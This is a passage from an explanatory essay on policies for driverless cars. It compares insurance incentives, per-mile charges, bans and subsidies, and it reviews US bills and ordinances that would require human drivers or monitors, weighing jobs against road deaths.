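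**Lower insurance premiums** could encourage people to switch to driverless cars without a ban. The insurance study that found 92 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars also found 88 percent fewer property damage claims, as John Stossel notes in his column for Reason, a libertarian magazine. If claims account for $1,000 of a driver's yearly premium, insurance for a machine with that record might cost about $900 less. Over 12 years, the saving would pay for $10,800 of sensors and software. But the data come from a professionally maintained taxi fleet, and nobody yet knows what an insurer would charge a family for a driverless car.

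Cheap insurance for machines doesn't by itself raise premiums for human drivers. Their premiums could even fall as the cars around them got better at avoiding collisions, but would rise if careful drivers switched to machines first and left insurers with the reckless ones.

Insurance also covers only part of the harm. Many American states require only about $25,000 of coverage for one person's injuries, while federal transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $13 million. A charge per mile could make up the difference. At $13 million per death, the extra deaths from human driving in this example come to about 12 cents a mile. If half of the people killed are someone other than the driver, a fair charge would be about 6 cents a mile, or $720 a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles. People who loved driving could pay it, and others would switch to self-driving cars. The money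 could go to crash victims, which might count as the compensation that Müller and Gogoll think people want. But the charge would also let rich people pay to endanger others while poorer people had to stop driving.

Lawmakers could instead make drivers pay more after a crash. Müller and Gogoll point out that although Germany's autobahns have no general speed limit, a driver can be liable if excessive speed was a major factor in a crash. A legislature could similarly let people drive but hold them to the machine's standard if they hurt someone. This respects liberty, but it helps victims only after the crash, and it may not deter drivers who think they are better than average.

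**A ban in city centers** would affect people who have the most alternatives, and a city could reverse it within weeks. But its benefit would be small. If a downtown has 2 percent of a region's traffic deaths and machines prevent four-fifths of them, deaths in the region would fall by 1.6 percent. A city could also make its downtown safer by closing some streets to all cars, which requires no new technology.

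**A ban on selling new human-driven cars** is less restrictive than a ban on driving because people can keep the cars they own. But buyers who wanted to keep driving would hold on to their old cars or pay more for used ones. Those cars would lack the newest emergency braking, so human driving might become more dangerous for a decade or more. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring good driver assistance in new cars for several years before the ban.

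**A subsidy** leaves everyone free to choose. If the government pays $5,000 toward each driverless car, and each car replaces 12,000 miles of average human driving a year for 12 years, about 720 cars would prevent one death, at a cost of $3.6 million. If two-thirds of the buyers would have bought the car anyway, the cost rises to about $11 million, still below the value the federal government assigns to a life. The government can't do this yet, because no company sells a car that drives itself everywhere, but it could already subsidize robotaxi rides for people who have lost their licenses.

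### Laws that keep a person at the wheel

American legislators have been much more interested in requiring human drivers than in banning them. In 2025, lawmakers in 25 states introduced 67 bills on autonomous vehicles, according to Route Fifty's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025). Many dealt with definitions, insurance and permits, but some would have required a human driver.

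New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9038A* (2026), the Take the Wheel Act, covers only vehicles for hire. It would require the person at the wheel to be "engaged in the task of driving", so watching the machine wouldn't be enough. The bill was still in the Senate's transportation committee in September 2026. Passing it would change little immediately. Jefferson reports that no company has approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state, and in February Hochul withdrew a plan that would have let municipalities outside New York City opt into driverless pilots. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law*, a rival bill that would set rules for driving without a human, is also in committee.

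Minneapolis came closer to adopting a human-driver rule. Four council members proposed that every driverless car in commercial service carry a licensed driver as a monitor, paid at least the minimum wage (Timar-Wilcox, 2026, *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars*). They wanted to protect road users and thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers. The council passed the rules, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed them as a back-door ban. An attempt to override the veto failed on October 15, with seven votes in favor, five against and nine needed (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Supporters plan to try again (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*).

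In October 2025, Boston councilors proposed an ordinance that would keep driverless taxis out until the city had studied their effect on jobs, and would require a human safety operator even then (Bloomberg Government, *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*, 2025). Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a human-driver requirement in 2025 (Dailyfly, *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules*) and another bill on automated commercial vehicles in May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles*, 2026).

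Opponents of driverless cars have had more success blocking permission. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) reports that labor groups stopped bills favorable to the industry in at least eight states in the first months of 2026. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* covers the union's August lawsuit over new rules that let companies apply to run driverless heavy trucks. On the other side, Waymo spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026 and funds a new advocacy group there. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Fossa want the public to take part in transport planning so that new technology doesn't serve only a few interests. So far, both sides' campaigns have given the most influence to the groups with the most money at stake.

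### Jobs and lives in the New York bill

Luis Sepulveda, the New York bill's Senate sponsor, says he isn't against the technology but can't support something that would leave so many people without an income. He told Stossel that over 100,000 people would lose their jobs "almost overnight". That speed is hard to believe of a company that had been testing eight cars in New York City. The Teamsters estimate that California's truck rules could eventually put around 400,000 jobs at risk (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). Both figures come from people campaigning against driverless vehicles, but the worry about jobs is reasonable, because companies save money on driverless taxis and trucks partly by not paying drivers.

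Piper replies that unemployment is low, and that Uber and Lyft drivers earn far less than the minimum wage once they pay for wear on their cars. This argument is stronger for the economy as a whole than for a 58-year-old driver who still owes money on the car.

Stossel says politicians who delay driverless cars have "blood on their hands", and points to the 100 Americans who die on the roads every day. That number covers all driving in the country, but the bill covers only vehicles for hire in one state. If the bill kept 100,000 drivers at work and each drove 30,000 miles a year at the average American death rate, about 36 people a year would die in crashes. Machines with a fifth of that rate would kill about seven, so the law would lead to about 29 more deaths a year, and probably fewer on New York City's slow streets.

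That is still a lot of deaths to accept to protect jobs when the state could compensate the drivers instead. Paying each displaced driver $20,000 would cost $2 billion, or about $7 million for each life saved over ten years. Sepulveda has said he would be open to a job-training arrangement and that Waymo should pay for the disruption. Charging the companies would raise fares, but passengers and pedestrians would get the safer cars without drivers having to bear the cost.

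### Which kind of compulsion improvement counts against

In the same column, Stossel opposes the New York bill on the grounds that self-driving cars learn from millions of miles of experience and "get better while we sleep". This argument is more convincing against the bill than for a ban on human driving. Supporters of a ban have to show that machines will keep getting safer, that people won't keep up, and that the difference justifies stopping everyone from driving. Opponents of a law that permanently requires human drivers only have to show that machines may become safer than the people it keeps at the wheel, which can be true even if human drivers improve too.

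A mistaken forecast also does less damage under a permit system than under a ban. If a state allows driverless taxis and they prove unsafe, it can withdraw their permits, as California did with Cruise, and people can keep driving. The Take the Wheel Act sets no safety standard for machines to meet and has no expiry date. It would treat a machine that never crashed the same as one that crashed twice as often as people.

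The argument that machines can improve is weaker against a rule like the one in Minneapolis. A car with a human monitor still drives itself and records its mistakes, so engineers can keep correcting the software. The rule mainly makes the taxis more expensive, because the company has to pay for both the machine and the monitor. Monitors can be useful when a car blocks an ambulance or gets stuck during a power cut. But as the machine makes fewer mistakes, the monitor has less to do and becomes more likely to miss those that still happen.

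A temporary rule would be easier to defend. Waymo's published safety data include no city with much snow, so its record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how its cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter. The council could require monitors for the first winter or two and then drop the requirement for any company whose cars had driven safely in snow.
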